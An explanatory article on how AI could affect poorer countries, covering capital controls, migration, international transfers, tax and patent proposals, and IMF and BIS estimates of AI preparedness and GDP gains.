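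Schindler and colleagues recommend starting with inexpensive pilots that have measurable goals, such as farming advice by text message, tutoring tools and software that helps tax officials choose whom to audit. Better tax collection could help pay for later projects. They also advise governments to begin work on electricity and internet networks alongside the pilots, because these networks take years to build.

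Roughly 670 million people in the world lack electricity, and about 85 percent of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. Around 35 million people gain access each year, but because the population is also growing, the number without power falls by only 5 million. At that rate, reaching everyone would take more than a century.

Private investors are unlikely to close the gap alone. Schindler and colleagues report that even in the African infrastructure sectors that attract the most private money, about half of projects have needed public support, usually shared financing or guarantees. Technology investment is also concentrated, with about 84 percent of Africa's $2.2 billion in venture capital in 2024 going to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. This money is least available to the poorest countries, which have the most to build.

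## What could other countries and international institutions do?

Alonso and colleagues offer no program for international institutions. They simulate what happens when savings cannot cross borders, and they mention migration and redistribution between countries in footnotes to their 2020 paper. Other economists have made more detailed proposals about tax, patents and access to AI.

### Closing the capital account

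With closed capital accounts, each region can invest only what its own households save, and the developing region avoids most of the slump that better robots cause in the main simulation. Wages there are low and firms use few robots, so firms want little extra capital when robots improve. The interest rate therefore barely rises, households have little reason to save more, and traditional capital stays in the region.

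The drawback of stopping savings from moving between the regions is that the developing region loses almost all of its long-run gain in consumption. In the model, returns eventually settle at the same level whether or not savings can move, and so does GDP. When σ = 3, the developing region's GDP ends up less than 0.2 percent higher than before, so nearly everything its households gain with open capital accounts is interest on what they lent to the advanced region.

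The advanced region loses very little when the lending stops. Its interest rate jumps only slightly higher than it would with open capital accounts, because the developing region is a fifteenth of its size and could never finance much of its investment.

Closing the capital account would protect workers in the developing region from the slump, at the expense of people rich enough to invest abroad. A government could instead leave the account open and buy foreign shares through a public fund, so that more people benefit from the returns. But a poor country would need spare money to start the fund.

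The argument for closing capital accounts also depends on savings flowing toward rich countries, but a newer model by IMF staff predicts the opposite. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect AI to raise productivity a lot in services that rich countries mostly sell at home, such as education and health care. In their model, these services become cheaper and rich countries' currencies lose some value, which helps their exports. The extra export income is larger than their additional investment, so they borrow less from abroad or lend more.

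Many low-income countries depend on money from abroad. If AI made rich countries more attractive to investors, much of the damage would come from foreign investment that never arrived, and controls on outflows could not prevent that.

### Migration and compensation

Alonso and colleagues write in a footnote that letting unskilled workers move to advanced countries could reduce divergence. In their basic model, a worker who moved would earn about 14 times as much. But migration would not narrow the income gap between rich and poor countries, because investment would adjust to the number of workers and wages would return to their old level.

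Migration has a larger effect in the version of the model with skilled and unskilled workers. The number of skilled workers is fixed, so an inflow of unskilled workers lowers unskilled wages in the advanced region and weakens the incentive to buy robots. In the developing region, unskilled workers become scarcer and earn more.

Migration could also affect which machines companies invent. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, cite an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that limits on immigration keep unskilled wages in rich countries high, which encourages inventors there to automate unskilled work. Companies can then cheaply introduce the resulting machines, such as self-checkout kiosks, in countries where workers are plentiful. Korinek and his co-authors concede that more migration would push down wages in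 rich countries and might increase inequality there.

Migration may also become a less realistic option as AI improves. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, summarize an IMF workshop from December 2025. Participants expected migration from poorer to richer countries to decline as rich countries needed fewer workers. They also thought governments would have stronger political reasons to restrict immigration if AI spread very quickly.

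The remaining option is compensation, but Alonso and colleagues call large-scale redistribution between countries "much less plausible" than redistribution within one. Korinek and colleagues explain why redistribution within a country is sometimes not enough. When an invention makes some people's skills or land more valuable, they receive a gain they did nothing to earn, so their government can tax part of it and compensate the losers without discouraging much useful activity. But when machines push down the price of a country's main exports, most of the winners live abroad, where its government cannot tax them to cover the loss. It can only share the loss more fairly among its own people.

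In the model, the transfer needed to stop the income gap from growing is small relative to the gains. In the most dramatic case, with σ = 3, it is about 1.7 percent of the advanced region's GDP each year, assuming both regions have the same population. The advanced region would still be about 36 percent richer than before, and the transfer would raise incomes in the developing region by more than a third. But 1.7 percent is more than twice the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, which few rich countries meet.

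### Changing the rules

Korinek and colleagues think transfers on this scale would be politically very difficult, so they look for rules that would leave more of the gains in developing countries from the start.

Korinek and colleagues also propose a way to tax technology companies that do business in a country but pay little tax there. A multinational can set the prices its subsidiaries charge each other so that its profits appear where taxes are low. The proposal would use a formula to divide each company's worldwide profit among countries. Suppose a company earns $10 billion and has 5 percent of its users in Kenya but makes only 1 percent of its sales there. Kenya could tax $500 million of profit under a formula based on users and $100 million under one based on sales. Sales are harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but Korinek and colleagues warn that a formula using only sales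 may disadvantage developing countries.

They also support a global minimum tax on multinationals. More than 130 countries agreed on a rate of 15 percent in October 2021. In June 2025, however, the G7 countries agreed to exempt US companies, which include most of the largest AI developers, from the tax's main provisions.

Another proposal is for developing countries to set up a joint competition authority. Some technology companies have a market value larger than the GDP of the countries they operate in, so a single small country has little power over them. The companies' home governments have little reason to act, because they share in the profits. When the European Union investigated Google, the US government accused Europe of being anti-American. The EU could persist because it acts for a large market. Developing countries would find it harder to agree on a policy, because they have less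 in common than EU members do and lack comparable institutions.

*Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2022), a later version of the same work, proposes weaker patents in developing countries. Inventors earn most of their money in rich countries, so they would lose little if poor countries could use their technology for free before the patents expired. International agreements already let governments license some life-saving inventions without the owner's consent. But many developing countries lack the capacity to use this right, and Korinek and colleagues say threats from rich countries deter others.

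Patent reform would also do less for AI than for medicine. A drug patent describes the drug, so another company can copy it once the law allows. AI developers can keep their algorithms and data secret, and weaker patents would not reveal them. Korinek and colleagues therefore also favor publicly funded research, disclosure of certain key algorithms and rules on sharing data. They argue that trade agreements have so far moved in the opposite direction. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada strengthened protections for technology companies, and those rules are hard to change because they are part of an international agreement.

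They also want governments to steer innovation toward technology that gives workers more to do. Rich countries could change which research they fund and stop taxing labor more heavily than capital, since the difference makes automation look cheaper than it is. Developing countries have little influence over what rich countries and China invent, but they can choose which technologies to adopt and adapt. If this worked, it would bring the world closer to the case in the 2018 IMF report where robots complement workers and poorer countries catch up.

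Steering technology is difficult because officials often cannot tell in advance what a technology will do. A chatbot might help a new call center worker answer harder questions, or it might take over the job. Steering also does harm if it delays machines that would have made goods cheaper. Still, rich countries might do some of it to help their own low-paid workers, which makes it more likely than a large transfer abroad.

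Korinek and colleagues are cautiously hopeful because governments are still writing the rules for AI. They also think rich countries have an interest in avoiding a backlash against globalization in the developing world.

### Preparedness and access

IMF staff have concentrated more on whether poor countries can obtain and use AI. Their main measure is the AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 countries from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to four parts:

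- digital infrastructure, such as internet connections
- human capital and labor market policies, including digital skills and how easily workers can change jobs
- innovation and economic integration, including research spending and openness to trade and investment
- regulation and ethics, including whether laws can adapt to digital business

On AI preparedness, Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. In the scores that Cerutti and colleagues list, low-income countries trail the United States most on regulation and ethics, then on digital infrastructure. Cerutti and colleagues still advise the least prepared countries to put infrastructure and skills first, which seems sensible because a good law does little for a firm without an internet connection.

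A low score on the index does not always mean low use of AI. Nigerian firms in the World Bank's survey used chatbots about as often as American ones, although Nigeria's score is less than half as high. The index may be a better guide to advanced uses of AI, which need reliable data and trained staff, than to whether people can use a chatbot.

Cerutti and colleagues use the index to estimate how much AI could raise TFP in each country over ten years:

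TFP gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect strongly. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI technology and less if it cannot. They put the resulting gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. The table shows the effect on GDP after ten years with full access, under high and low assumptions about AI's effect on productivity.

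| Country group | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia and Belarus | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
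| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, but this widens the income gap very little. If average income in the United States starts at 15 times that of a poorer country, it would be about 15.4 times as high after ten years in the high case. In the 2020 model's most dramatic case, it is about 21 times as high. The newer estimate is smaller partly because Cerutti and colleagues treat AI as a general rise in productivity and do not model machines replacing workers. It also covers only a decade, while the 2020 figure is for the very long run.

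They then test the effect of restricted access. If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China got only half the productivity gain, their GDP gains would fall by about 1 percentage point on average. The US gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries.

In another scenario, these countries raise their preparedness to the level of the best performer in their group, which for low-income countries means a rise from 0.38 to 0.48. Cerutti and colleagues conclude that this would narrow the gap only partly. Their formula makes the productivity gain proportional to preparedness, so the gain would be about a quarter larger. Since halving the gain lowers GDP by about 1 point, raising it by a quarter should add roughly half a point. The low-income group's GDP would then rise by a little over 3 percent, still well below the US figure. The formula assumes that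 preparedness increases the productivity gain, so the exercise cannot show that it does.

By these estimates, the harm from losing access would be about twice the benefit of better preparedness. Losing access was a real possibility when Cerutti and colleagues were writing, because the Biden administration was planning country-by-country limits on exports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them. Cerutti and colleagues also see hope in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a capable model that others can use and adapt and that reportedly needed less computing power than its rivals. Open models make it harder for any single government to cut off access, although countries still need chips and electricity to run them.

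Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about preparedness. In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, they assume that AI adds 0.5 percent a year to productivity in the United States for a decade. At current levels of preparedness, GDP would rise by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If countries closed half their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would be less than 1 point.

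The effect is larger partly because their scenario assumes a bigger improvement in the least prepared countries. To get halfway to the United States, the low-income group would have to reach a preparedness score of about 0.57, close to Greece's current score. The two studies also group countries differently. The BIS economists count South Korea and Singapore as emerging economies, while Cerutti and colleagues count them as advanced, so the BIS result is less informative about the poorest countries.

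Poorer countries would have to improve their AI preparedness faster than rich ones just to keep up. Gambacorta and colleagues estimate that the same improvement adds about 0.6 percentage points to short-run growth in advanced economies but only 0.45 points in emerging ones. Their 2025 BIS working paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, covers 56 economies and 16 industries. Rich countries gain more because more of their output comes from office-based industries such as finance.

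### What the IMF can do

The IMF monitors its members' economies, gives them training and technical assistance, and brings governments and experts together. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend that its monitoring treat AI as a shock that could affect countries very differently. They also want better and faster data on who uses AI, where companies invest in it and which jobs it changes. Such data would help a country like the Philippines notice a decline in outsourced work before it showed up in tax revenue.

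Their note came out on April 3, 2026, according to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page. It mainly records the workshop, where participants discussed two scenarios for the next five years. AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s in both. In one, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slowed its spread. In the other, companies adopted it quickly across the economy, and manufacturing returned to rich countries faster as robots reduced labor costs.

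Participants expected tax problems to be worst in countries that buy AI services from abroad. Such a country loses income tax when workers lose their jobs, but the companies whose AI replaced them earn their profits elsewhere. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore call for international cooperation on taxation, as Korinek and colleagues did. They also call for compatible technical standards.

They also suggest that governments give small businesses access to shared infrastructure or publicly provided AI models. Neighboring countries could do this together by building a regional data center where electricity is most reliable and combining their records on crops or diseases, which would be more useful for training AI than one small country's data. The governments would first have to agree on privacy rules, where to put the data center and who pays for it.

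The note's recommendations come with no new loans or grants, and the IMF cannot force the United States to sell chips or Chinese companies to keep releasing open models. Cerutti and colleagues assume that "international support" would help poor countries become better prepared, but they do not say how much it would cost or who would provide it.
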